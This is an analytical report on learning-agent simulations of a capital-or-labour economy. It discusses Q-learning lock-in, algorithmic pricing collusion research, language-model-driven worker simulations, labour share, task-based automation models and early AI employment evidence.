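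| β | Labour ratio, random choice | Labour ratio, indifference point | Capital per head, random choice | Capital per head, indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 × 10^5 | 8 × 10^5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 |

Random agents would thus reproduce the published rise in production with β, but not the fall in the labour ratio. At β = 0.9 they would have about a fortieth of the capital of agents at the indifference point, a small gap compared with the twenty orders of magnitude between β = 0.1 and β = 0.9.

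The baseline matters even more for capital strength, the score for how capital-intensive the most productive process was. Suppose there are two processes, with β = 0.3 and β = 0.7, and 100 agents who each have 1,000 units of capital and 100 of labour. If they choose at random, each process gets about 25 capital providers and 25 labourers. The process with β = 0.7 then produces about 12,500 units and the other about 5,000. The capital-intensive process produces more even though no agent has learned to favour it, because the same inputs yield more there when capital is plentiful. Random agents should therefore score close to the maximum if there are enough of them to supply all the processes.

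So a high capital strength isn't evidence that learning agents prefer capital-intensive processes. To show such a preference, Korecki and Carissimo would need to count how many agents chose each process and compare the counts with the even spread that random choice produces. A low score would be more informative. With two processes, each run scores either 0 or 1. The published average rises with the number of processes, so it must have been below 1 when there were few, which means that the less capital-intensive process produced more in some of those runs. Random agents would seldom produce that result, but learning agents could if they had settled early on the poorer process and never managed to switch together.

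A run with random agents would also narrow down the possible causes of the unexplained effect of population size. Random agents have a labour ratio of about one half whether there are 4 of them or 1,024, so the increase that Korecki and Carissimo found in larger populations must depend on how agents respond to their rewards. Another run could test whether it depends on Q-learning in particular, using agents that occasionally switch to the role that has recently earned more. If their labour ratio also rose with population size, the cause would more likely be the distribution of capital than the learning method.

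## How much depends on how the agents learn?

When there is only one process, almost any agents that respond to pay will split between capital and labour in about the same way. The learning method matters more when agents have to find a good process among many. Korecki and Carissimo found that production was higher with a high learning rate (α) and a low discount factor (γ), and highest with an exploration rate (ε) of 0.02. They averaged all their other results over the learning settings, so it is unclear whether the labour ratio or capital strength also depended on these settings.

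### What each setting does

After each round, an agent moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards r + γ · max Q, its reward plus a discounted estimate of future rewards. The learning rate α sets the size of that move. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) explains that an estimate needs roughly 1/α observations to catch up with a change in rewards. With α = 0.01 that means about 100 tries of the action, and with α = 1 the agent remembers only the last one. A lower α averages out more noise but makes the estimate slower to follow change. Both effects matter in the capital-or-labour game, because rewards fluctuate as other agents experiment and also drift upwards as capital accumulates.

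The exploration rate ε stays constant in this game, so agents with ε above 0 never stop experimenting, but they spread their experiments over all the available actions. With 512 actions, an agent with the highest ε in the study, 0.1, picks any particular one at random only about once in 5,120 rounds, which is longer than a whole run. In a tenth of the settings, ε was 0, so agents made no random experiments.

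Agents also experiment because their initial estimates are random numbers between 0 and 100. An agent starts with the action it rates highest and moves on to the next if that action pays less than expected. This search ends once an action regularly pays more than 100, because no untried action can then look better. At the indifference point of a process with β = 0.9, each agent earns 72 in the first round and about 118 in the second, so agents who are lucky early may stop searching almost immediately.

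The discount factor γ is an odd setting for a stateless agent. It accounts for actions that lead to better or worse situations later, but a stateless agent doesn't distinguish between situations, so the formula adds the same bonus, γ · max Q, to whichever action the agent tried. If rewards are constant, this doesn't affect which action looks best. For example, if one action always gives a reward of 60 and another 50, the estimates settle at 60 and 50 with γ = 0, and at 600 and 590 with γ = 0.9.

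γ does change the speed of learning. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, split the update into two parts. One part moves the estimate towards what the reward would be worth if it continued forever, r/(1−γ), at the rate α(1−γ). The other moves it towards the agent's highest estimate, at the rate αγ. For the action with the highest estimate, the second part is zero, so with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the agent updates that estimate at a rate of only 0.01.

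The second part can raise the estimate for any other action even when that action fails. Suppose the agent's favourite action has an estimate of 1,000 and another has an estimate of 400. With the same settings, trying the other action and earning nothing raises that action's estimate to 450.

### How growing rewards lock an agent in

An agent updates only its reward estimate for the action it takes, so its estimates for other actions go out of date. This does little harm if rewards stay roughly constant, but in the capital-or-labour game rewards can grow by many orders of magnitude.

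Suppose an agent can choose between actions A and B, with α = 0.1, γ = 0 and ε = 0.02, and has favoured A since the start. Both rewards grow by 1 per cent per round, roughly the rate in a process with β = 0.9 around round 1,000, and B always pays 50 per cent more than A. A now pays 5,000. The agent's estimate is about 4,550 for A but still 50 for B.

The agent tries B by chance and earns 7,500. Its estimate for B rises by a tenth of the difference, to 795, which is still below its estimate for A, so it goes back to A. With these settings it tries B about once in 100 rounds. By the next try, A pays about 13,500 and the agent's estimate for A is about 12,300. B now pays about 20,300, which raises its estimate to about 2,700. The agent has earned more from B than from A both times, but B's estimate is further behind A's than it was after the first try.

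If this continues, B overtakes A only if it pays many times as much. The table gives the multiple for an agent who tries B exactly once every 100 rounds:

| Learning rate α | Multiple needed when γ = 0 | Multiple needed when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A higher discount factor makes the lock-in much worse, except at α = 1, because the agent's estimate for its favourite action includes a large sum for future rewards, which its estimate for B has to match. At α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent has the opposite problem and will switch to an action that pays slightly less. Growth slows later in the run, which weakens the lock-in. With growth of 0.2 per cent per round, roughly the rate at the end of a run with β = 0.9, B would still need to pay about two and a half times as much as the favourite when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.

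This would explain why production in the capital-or-labour game was higher with fast learning and little discounting. Agents with those settings can abandon an early choice when they find a better one, which agents with slow learning and a high γ mostly can't do. Korecki and Carissimo's averages combine both kinds of agent.

An easy way to test the explanation is to divide each reward by the average reward in that round, which would remove the growth without changing which action earns the highest reward. If the learning settings then mattered much less, the lock-in was responsible for their effect.

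### Fast learners in a routing game

Carissimo and colleagues studied the learning rate in a game where rewards don't grow. In it, 100 stateless Q-learners repeatedly choose between three routes across a network, each trying to keep its own travel time low. If half take the upper route and half the lower, every trip takes 1.5 units of time, the best the group can do. The third route crosses between the other two, using the quick part of each, and is never slower than either, whatever the other agents do. A single agent that switches to it cuts its travel time from 1.5 to about 1. But when every agent takes it, every trip takes 2. This is the equilibrium, since an agent that went back to the upper or lower route would also take 2. Closing the third route would make every agent better off, which is known as Braess's paradox.

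The researchers ran 40 simulations for each combination of settings, each lasting 100,000 rounds with ε = 0.01 and no discounting. The agents' average cost fell suddenly towards the optimum, rose slowly back towards 2, and then fell again, so they didn't settle at the equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues attribute these cycles to out-of-date estimates, since agents learn nothing about the routes they aren't using.

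The cycles were shortest and the average cost was lowest at learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.01, the agents spent long stretches near the equilibrium. Giving agents more information, by letting them also update their estimates for routes they hadn't taken, raised the average cost. When they updated the estimates for all three routes at the same speed, the cycles could disappear.

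The best learning rate for the group wasn't the best for an individual. When everyone else used 0.6, a single agent did best with about 0.01, because the others kept changing routes and a slow learner could average out the resulting noise. When everyone else learned slowly, a single fast learner did better. Carissimo and colleagues found no learning rate that all agents would keep if each could choose its own. They conclude that the agents' designers would have to coordinate their settings to produce cycles with good average results.

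This makes the capital-or-labour game harder to interpret, because all agents in a run also learn at the same rate. The high production of fast learners shows what a population can produce if somebody sets everyone's learning rate high. Korecki and Carissimo don't report whether an individual agent would earn more by learning slowly. If it would, a population of self-interested agents might not stay in the productive range.

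Agents who learn at different speeds can also end up with unequal results. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates two groups of commuters who start from different places. One of its networks is a simplified version of the Amsterdam metro, before and after the city adds new lines. At equilibrium, the new lines reduce both the total travel cost and the gap between the groups. But when one group learns faster, it can take advantage of a new route before the other adapts, so an expansion can raise both efficiency and inequality. In a game where agents save their rewards, this early advantage could last, because the gains would keep earning more.

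### The dispute over pricing programs

Economists have studied the effects of the learning rule most closely in simulations of pricing programs. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an influential experiment in which Q-learning programs set the prices of competing firms. The programs could observe past prices. Without being instructed to cooperate, they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to respond to a rival's price cut with a period of low prices. This looked like collusion without an agreement, which competition law is poorly equipped to deal with. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites evidence of a similar effect at German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

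Stateless programs are closer to the agents in the capital-or-labour game. They keep no record of what the rival charged, so they can't punish a price cut, yet their prices can stay high too. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced this to Q-learning updating only the value of the chosen action. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains the effect mathematically. In its example of price competition, high prices can persist if each program learns only from the price it charged, but the programs always end up competing if each also calculates what the price it didn't charge would have earned.

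Others blame a lack of exploration. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that programs appear to collude because they haven't explored enough to learn that undercutting is profitable. According to Carissimo and colleagues' summary of that work, the high prices disappear if programs explore by trying the competitive price instead of a random one. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, list further reasons for doubt. In one study, the programs punished price rises as well as price cuts, which would make little sense as a way of enforcing high prices. In another study, more advanced programs outearned Q-learning without colluding.

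Xu and Zhao's result explains how both sides could find support in simulations. They prove that in a broad class of pricing games, if stateless programs keep exploring, however rarely, only the competitive outcome survives in the long run. But the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises, so a simulation of ordinary length can end while prices are still high.

The delay comes from the bonus that γ adds to failed experiments. When two programs undercut each other, they gradually learn that very low prices earn little. But whenever one of them randomly tries an unprofitable low price, the bonus raises its estimate for that price again, which undoes some of that learning. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, stopping just one of the two firms from trying unprofitable prices allowed both to reach the competitive outcome in a reasonable time.

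The timing of moves also matters. Conjeaud and colleagues let two firms change their prices at random moments and varied how often both did so at the same time. Stateless programs stopped colluding when they seldom moved together, but programs that could see the rival's current price kept colluding almost regardless of how often they did. Most earlier studies had assumed that the firms always move simultaneously or take turns.

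The capital-or-labour game has all the features that this research found to matter for stateless agents: the agents update only the action they took, explore little and move simultaneously, and the discount factor γ goes up to 0.99. As a result, 5,000 rounds may be too few to show where the agents would end up, in which case some of the published averages describe agents that are still learning. Collusion isn't a concern here because the game has no prices.

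A useful check, suggested by the pricing studies, is to let each agent update all its estimates in every round, using what each action would have earned. That would remove the lock-in, because no estimate could go out of date. It wouldn't free agents who are stuck together in a poor process, because the calculation would correctly show that an agent who moves alone earns nothing.

### Do people learn like this?

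A firm could use Q-learning to set its prices, so a simulation of pricing programs can use the same learning rule as the real programs. The agents in the capital-or-labour game stand for people or businesses, so their learning rule is an assumption about human behaviour. Korecki and Carissimo chose Q-learning because it suits changing rewards, and didn't compare it with data on how people choose.

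The economist W. Brian Arthur proposed in 1991 that modellers should fit their agents' learning to human choices. His agents give each action a strength, choose each action with a probability proportional to its strength, and add what they earn to the strength of the action they took. He fitted a version of this rule to experiments from the early 1950s, in which people repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs. The fitted agents learned at about the same pace as the people had. They usually found the better option if it was clearly better, but could settle on the worse one if the two were close.

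Alvin Roth and Ido Erev developed a similar rule in the 1990s and applied it to games between several players. Suppose two actions have strengths of 60 and 40. The agent picks the first with a probability of 60 per cent. If it picks the second and earns 20, the second action's strength rises to 60 and the next choice is even. A Q-learner with estimates of 60 and 40 and ε = 0.02 would pick the first action 99 per cent of the time. Roth and Erev's agents keep trying actions that have brought fairly good rewards, and a large reward immediately makes them more likely to repeat an action. Both features should make it easier for them to abandon an early choice when rewards are growing.

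In a 1998 paper, Erev and Roth tested a reinforcement learning rule on all the experiments they could find that had at least 100 rounds and an equilibrium in which players must randomise. A version with one adjustable number predicted people's choices better than the equilibrium did, even when Erev and Roth estimated that number from other experiments. Adding forgetting and some experimentation to the rule improved the predictions further.

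People also learn from rewards they missed. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published a model in which players give some weight to what their other options would have paid. It generally fitted experimental data better than a rule that ignores those payoffs, though not in every kind of game. Human learners therefore seem to fall between agents that update their estimate of only the action they chose and agents that update their estimates of every action. In the pricing studies, these two extremes can lead to opposite results.

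Michailidis and colleagues cite studies from outside the laboratory in which simple reinforcement learning reproduced the observed behaviour of commuters. Commuters make nearly the same choice every day and soon find out how long the journey took. If each round of the capital-or-labour game were a month, a run would last more than 400 years, whereas people decide whether to live from work or from investments only a few times in their lives. They base that decision on advice, published wages and other people's experience. The laboratory results support trial-and-error learning as a description of frequent choices with quick feedback, but they provide little evidence about rare decisions like this one.

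Some models of more complete economies use more capable learners, such as the households trained by deep learning in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but agents that optimise better don't necessarily behave more like people.

### Workers played by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models to make the agents' decisions. The program describes a worker's situation in words and asks the model what that worker would do. *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for this approach. Hand-written rules need an expert to revise them for every new setting, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and computing power. A language model can respond to an unfamiliar situation without either. It can also take account of details that are hard to put into an equation, such as a worker's age, occupation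 and worries.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, used the method to study wages in China. They simulated 1,000 workers over five years, with ages, occupations and wages that match national statistics. Each year, a language model decides whether each employed worker stays put, changes occupation, learns new skills or leaves work. Fixed rules then determine the consequences. For example, a successful skill upgrade raises the wage by 21 per cent, and a failed one costs 5 per cent.

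In the main run, average pay in the top tenth of workers rose from 5.27 to 7.66 times that in the bottom tenth. The number of workers in routine jobs fell from 276 to 100, and the number in jobs highly exposed to AI fell from 180 to 1. A simulated training subsidy for low-paid workers narrowed the wage gap somewhat from the third year on.

Unlike Korecki and Carissimo, Hu and colleagues report a random-choice baseline. They ran the simulation 30 times with and without AI shocks, and obtained these average wage ratios after five years:

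| Who decides | With AI shocks | Without AI shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
| Random choice | 5.68 | 5.77 |

When workers choose at random, the AI shocks make no clear difference, since the gap between 5.68 and 5.77 is well within the variation between runs. So the effect depends on the language model's choices, not on the rules alone. Those choices also lead to a higher ratio than random choice when there are no AI shocks. If these runs started near 5.27, as the main run did, more than half of the increase with the language model would have happened without the shocks.

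The rules still contribute a lot to the size of the increase. A worker who upgrades successfully every year for five years ends up with 2.6 times the original wage, because the 21 per cent raises compound. The simulation leaves out firms and labour demand, so nothing limits how many skilled workers the economy can employ or reduces the reward for skills as they become common. Hu and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and describe their results as evidence about a mechanism, not a forecast.

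The choice of language model also matters. With three other models, the final ratios were 8.78, 9.49 and 9.82. The gap widened with all four models, but the largest increase was nearly twice the smallest. The AI traders in the market experiments described earlier varied similarly from one model to another.

Agents run by a language model still have some hand-written behaviour. Hu and colleagues tell a worker with medium exposure to AI that some colleagues have lost their positions and that "You're worried but not yet panicking." That wording suggests a response, and calmer wording might produce different choices. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary with the wording of prompts, but they report no test of alternatives. For workers in highly exposed jobs, they also set the odds by rule, with a 54 per cent chance of changing occupation or leaving work and a 46 per cent chance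 of staying with a 25 per cent pay cut.

Liu and colleagues' model similarly combines a language model with a formula. The language model proposes how likely a household is to work and how much of its income it will spend. The formula can then adjust both according to a sentiment index, so that pessimistic households work more and spend less. If spending falls in a simulated recession, part of the fall comes from the formula.

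Language models are also trained on text about the economies they are supposed to simulate. Liu and colleagues base their households' ages and incomes on American data from 2018, and the model's training text probably includes descriptions of that economy and of the standard relationships between unemployment, wages and prices. A simulation that reproduces those relationships may be repeating that text. The same applies to Hu and colleagues' workers, since much published commentary predicts that AI will hit routine jobs and recommends learning new skills. To test for this, researchers could simulate events that happened after the model was trained, or invent an economy in which the familiar relationships shouldn't hold.

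The agents may also be too similar. One model plays all 1,000 workers, so if it overestimates people's willingness to retrain, it does so for every worker. Hu and colleagues count 3,289 attempts to upgrade skills in the five years of their main scenario, or about two for every three workers per year. With the subsidy, between 93 and 97 per cent of eligible workers took part in training each year, which seems high for a voluntary scheme. Adding more workers or repeating the simulation can't correct a bias that all the workers share. The 30 repeats measure only how much the results vary by chance, so they can't test whether Chinese workers would decide as the model does.

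Agents can instead learn directly from records of what people did. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, trained simulated households to imitate the decisions in household data. The simulated distribution of consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9 per cent. Changes in an individual household's behaviour were harder to predict, especially changes in hours worked.

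## Does a falling number of labourers mean that workers are displaced?

A falling number of labourers does not by itself mean that workers are displaced. In the capital-or-labour game, the labour ratio falls when more agents find that their capital earns more than their work. Every agent starts with capital, so any of them can stop working and live on the returns, whereas most people who lose a job to a machine don't own the machine.

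### Five changes that can happen separately

Suppose a translation agency buys software that drafts every text. The software takes over one of the translators' tasks, but they may all keep their jobs and revise the drafts. If cheaper translations attract many more customers, the translators' pay may even rise. If not, the agency may cut their pay or lay some of them off, and those who are laid off are unemployed until they find other work. Wages may also become a smaller share of the agency's income without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. A translator with enough savings may also stop working and live on investments.

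The labour ratio measures only this last change. In the game, capital never does a labourer's work, and nobody is unemployed. Korecki and Carissimo don't report what labourers earned or what share of total output they received, although anyone with the code could calculate both.

The labour ratio isn't a reliable guide to the labour share either. The two are equal at the indifference point, where all agents earn the same, but elsewhere they can differ widely. When agents choose at random in a process with β = 0.9, half of them work and together receive a tenth of the output. In the earlier example of ten agents with one rich owner of capital, the economy would count as barely automated by its labour ratio of 0.9, but the nine workers together receive 30 per cent of the output.

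### A smaller share of a larger output

In each process p of the game, labourers receive the fraction 1−βp of the output Yp. Adding up over all processes and dividing by total output gives the labour share of the whole economy:

labour share = Σ (1−βp) · Yp / Σ Yp

This is the average of 1−β, with each process weighted by how much it produces.

Suppose two processes, with β = 0.3 and β = 0.8, each produce 50 units. Labourers receive 70 per cent of the first 50 and 20 per cent of the second, which is 35 + 10 = 45 units out of 100. Later, the first process accounts for 10 per cent of output and the second for 90 per cent, so the labour share is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25. If total output has grown tenfold, to 1,000 units, labourers receive 250 units, more than five times their earlier income, even though their share has fallen from 45 to 25 per cent.

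If output had grown only to 150 units, workers would receive 37.5 units and be worse off than before. They would break even at 180 units, because a quarter of 180 is the 45 units they received before. To tell whether workers have lost income when the labour share falls, we therefore also need to know how much output has grown.

A falling labour share doesn't imply unemployment either. The US labour share reached a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026). But unemployment in June was 4.2 per cent, which the Federal Reserve associates with full employment, according to Fortune (2026).

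### When machines take over tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks instead of processes. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the best-known version, in which production consists of many tasks, each performed by either people or machines. Automation lets machines take over some tasks that people used to do.

A small example shows the three effects in their model. Suppose production requires ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of total spending. People do six and capital does four, so the labour share is 60 per cent. Then a machine takes over one of the six.

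The displacement effect is the loss of that task, which reduces the labour share to 50 per cent. (Acemoglu and Restrepo use "displacement" for lost tasks, whether or not anyone loses a job.)

The productivity effect, by contrast, raises demand for labour. Firms automate a task because the machine is cheaper, so output grows and they need more labour for the remaining five tasks. If output grows by 20 per cent, labour income returns to 60, which is half of 120. If the machine is only slightly cheaper than a worker and output grows by 5 per cent, labour income falls from 60 to 52.5. With the same number of people working, the average wage then falls by an eighth. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they replace people without making the economy much richer.

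The third effect, reinstatement, comes from new tasks for people. If a new task done by people replaces an old one done by machines, the labour share returns to 60 per cent.

The balance among the three effects has changed over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster task displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates as showing that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but made up for only about half of them from 1987 to 2017.

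New tasks are hard to count, so researchers often count new job titles instead. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Among professionals it was 74 per cent. Studies differ on whether new work has been appearing faster or more slowly. In Autor's data, titles added in the previous decade accounted for 3.8 per cent of labour in 1990 and 11.4 per cent in 2000. An earlier study that used different catalogues of job titles found a fall from 8.2 to 4.4 per cent over the same period.

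The number of new tasks can make a large difference to a simulation's result. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40 per cent if automation creates no new tasks, and at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully balance the automated ones. The capital-or-labour game has no tasks, so it can't represent this effect.

### New technology, or a choice among old ones?

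The ten-task economy is also a Cobb–Douglas process, with β equal to the fraction of tasks that capital performs. Automating one more task raises β from 0.4 to 0.5. In the capital-or-labour game, each process has a fixed β, so production moves from β = 0.4 to β = 0.5 only when agents switch to a second process that was already available.

Suppose that capital and labour can move freely between the two processes with β = 0.3 and β = 0.8 to wherever they earn most, the number of workers is fixed, and only the amount of capital grows. Wages then stay the same as long as both processes are running, because the economy can absorb the extra capital by moving workers into the process with β = 0.8. When that process has grown from half of output to nine tenths, total output has risen by 80 per cent and labour income is still 45. Once the other process has closed, more capital raises wages. The tenfold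 growth in the earlier example would also need something else, such as better technology.

With fixed technology and competitive pay, accumulating capital can reduce labour's share of income but not wages. A new technology can reduce both, as the so-so machine did. The worry that automation will make workers poorer is mainly about new technology, which the game does not include.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because firms in a task model also choose between existing methods. Korinek and colleagues assume that a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. If a worker costs $30 for a task and a machine costs $40, the firm uses the worker. If wages rise by two thirds because capital has become plentiful elsewhere in the economy, the worker costs $50 and the firm switches to the machine, although nobody has invented anything. This is probably the best argument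 for interpreting the game's shift towards a high β as automation. But unlike some other agent-based models, the game has no firms to make this choice, and the machine in this example replaces the worker completely.

### Does more capital lower labour's share?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by one per cent relative to the cost of capital. In a Cobb–Douglas process the elasticity is one, so if capital per worker doubles, wages also double relative to the cost of capital. This keeps the shares of income going to capital and labour fixed.

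If the elasticity is below one, firms find it hard to use the extra capital without more workers. Workers become so valuable that relative wages more than double, and the labour share rises. If it is above one, capital replaces labour easily and the labour share falls. The table shows what happens when capital per worker doubles in an economy that starts with a labour share of 60 per cent and keeps the same technology:

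| Elasticity of substitution | Wages relative to the return on capital | New labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 10 | 88% |
| 0.5 | × 4 | 75% |
| 0.9 | × 2.2 | 62% |
| 1 | × 2 | 60% |
| 1.5 | × 1.6 | 54% |

Each process in the capital-or-labour game has an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of one, but the elasticity for the whole economy can be higher because agents can switch processes. Whenever capital growth shifts production towards processes with a high β, the labour share falls even though the technology is the same, as it does when capital grows in an economy with an elasticity above one.

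Most of the evidence suggests that the real elasticity is below one. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to one to make the Cobb–Douglas function look reasonable. But the least precise estimates tended to be the largest, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish a noisy estimate if it was high. Correcting for this publication bias lowered the average to 0.5.

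Their preferred figure is 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that reaches 0.6. They moved from 0.5 to 0.3 by giving more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries, and to studies that use information about the return on capital as well as wages. They acknowledge that other researchers might weight the studies differently.

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analysed 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies and put the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. They found that the estimates differ mainly because researchers model technological change differently, whereas Gechert and colleagues found that the choice of model makes little systematic difference. Both teams reject the Cobb–Douglas function.

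This is a serious problem for the game as an account of the falling labour share, because it would have to attribute the fall to capital accumulation, which raises the labour share when the elasticity is below one. Gechert and colleagues make the same objection to explanations by Thomas Piketty and by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman. Other explanations, such as automation, offshoring and the growing dominance of a few large firms, don't need a high elasticity.

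The estimates come from decades when most machines needed people to operate them. AI that could do most tasks unaided might replace labour much more easily than those machines did, and the estimates would then be a poor guide.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a task model to calculate how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published the work in September 2026. The model is equilibrium-style, with markets determining most wages and returns, but it also includes the search for new jobs.

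The model divides workers into two groups by occupation. About 62 per cent have cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, and AI can affect only these occupations. When AI automates some of their tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers, but wages in these occupations adjust slowly, closing half of the gap to their new level each year. Until wages have adjusted, employers lay people off. The unemployed can look for work in either group, but are much less likely to find it outside their own.

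The three scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces people instead of assisting them, how many new tasks appear, and how hard it is to change occupation. Korinek and colleagues chose these values to cover the range of published opinion and attach no probabilities to them. The results for the start of 2030, compared with an economy without AI, are:

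| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

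The fall in the labour share comes mostly from lost tasks. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 per cent of the work and replaces people in three quarters of it, or 9 per cent of all work. New tasks offset a quarter of that loss, leaving a net loss of about 6.75 per cent. This alone would reduce the labour share from 60 to about 56 per cent. Two smaller effects roughly cancel out. The remaining human work becomes more expensive relative to automated work, and firms can't easily do without it, which raises the labour share by about 2 per cent. Capital also becomes more expensive, which lowers it by about 1.5 per cent.

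In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter, from 60 to 45 per cent, but total labour income hardly changes because the economy is a third larger. The average wage of those who still have a job rises by almost 10 per cent. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 per cent less than they would without AI, while other workers together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. The income of capital owners rises by 81 per cent.

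Whether the loss of tasks leads to low wages or to unemployment depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust immediately, cognitive wages are 42 per cent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages close only a tenth of the gap each year, cognitive wages are 2.8 per cent higher than without AI, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. AI takes over the same tasks in both cases, so neither wages nor unemployment alone would show how much work it has automated.

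The supply of capital has an equally large effect. If investors respond weakly to higher returns, capital becomes scarce and the average wage in the extreme scenario falls by 9.2 per cent. If they supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the average wage rises by 30.1 per cent.

Some of the omissions make the results look better for workers. In the model, unemployed people don't cut their spending, so they don't cause further job losses, and robots don't improve. A cognitive worker who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage of the new one, whereas in reality people who change occupation after losing their job usually take a pay cut.

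### What employment data show so far

By the middle of 2026, American data didn't show widespread job losses from AI, but employment of young people in exposed occupations had lagged behind that of their peers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records of millions of workers up to June. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

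The 19 per cent is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost their job. It could arise if employment grew by 10 per cent in the less exposed occupations and fell by 11 per cent in the exposed ones. Firms can also create such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

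Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined the 2025 version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which reported a gap of 16 per cent, and considered it flawed to diagnose AI as the cause. The gap has since widened, which makes a temporary disturbance a less likely explanation but doesn't identify the cause.

Unemployment figures don't show the same pattern. Fortune reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic and one of Korinek's co-authors, found that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. Both findings can be true, because graduates who can't find a first job in programming may take other work or stay at university. Those who are unemployed have no previous programming job, so they aren't counted as unemployed programmers.

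The evidence from the United States and France is incomplete. The European Central Bank concluded in June 2026 that AI had shifted American jobs away from occupations in which it can easily replace people. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) finds that it is too early to determine the total effect in France. It notes a slowdown in youth employment, and redundancies in finance and IT that firms attribute to AI, sometimes to hide other reasons.

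French firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, according to a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais. Two thirds of the firms with at least 20 employees already used generative AI. The surveyed firms didn't expect their selling prices to fall much. If prices do fall little, customers will have little reason to buy more, and the productivity effect will create fewer jobs than it would with lower prices.

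These data describe an early stage of adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 per cent of the work in the US economy and that firms used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of all work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation, so early figures may make the effect on jobs look worse than it will turn out to be.

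None of these studies measures how many people stop working because their capital earns more, which is what the capital-or-labour game measures. To compare the game with a real economy, researchers would need to track individuals' wealth and working hours over time and separate people who left work to live on their investments from those who lost a job, retired on a pension or became ill.

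## What changes when learning agents work in a fuller economy?

A drift towards capital-intensive production is much less certain in a fuller economy than in the capital-or-labour game. In the game, capital never wears out, nobody consumes anything, and agents can sell any amount at the same price. Other researchers have put learning agents into simulated economies with depreciation, consumption, changing prices, limited demand or the risk of bankruptcy. They weren't studying automation, and none of their models combines all these features with a choice between processes. But each feature affects a different step in the argument that accumulated capital shifts production away from labour.

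### Households that work, save and consume

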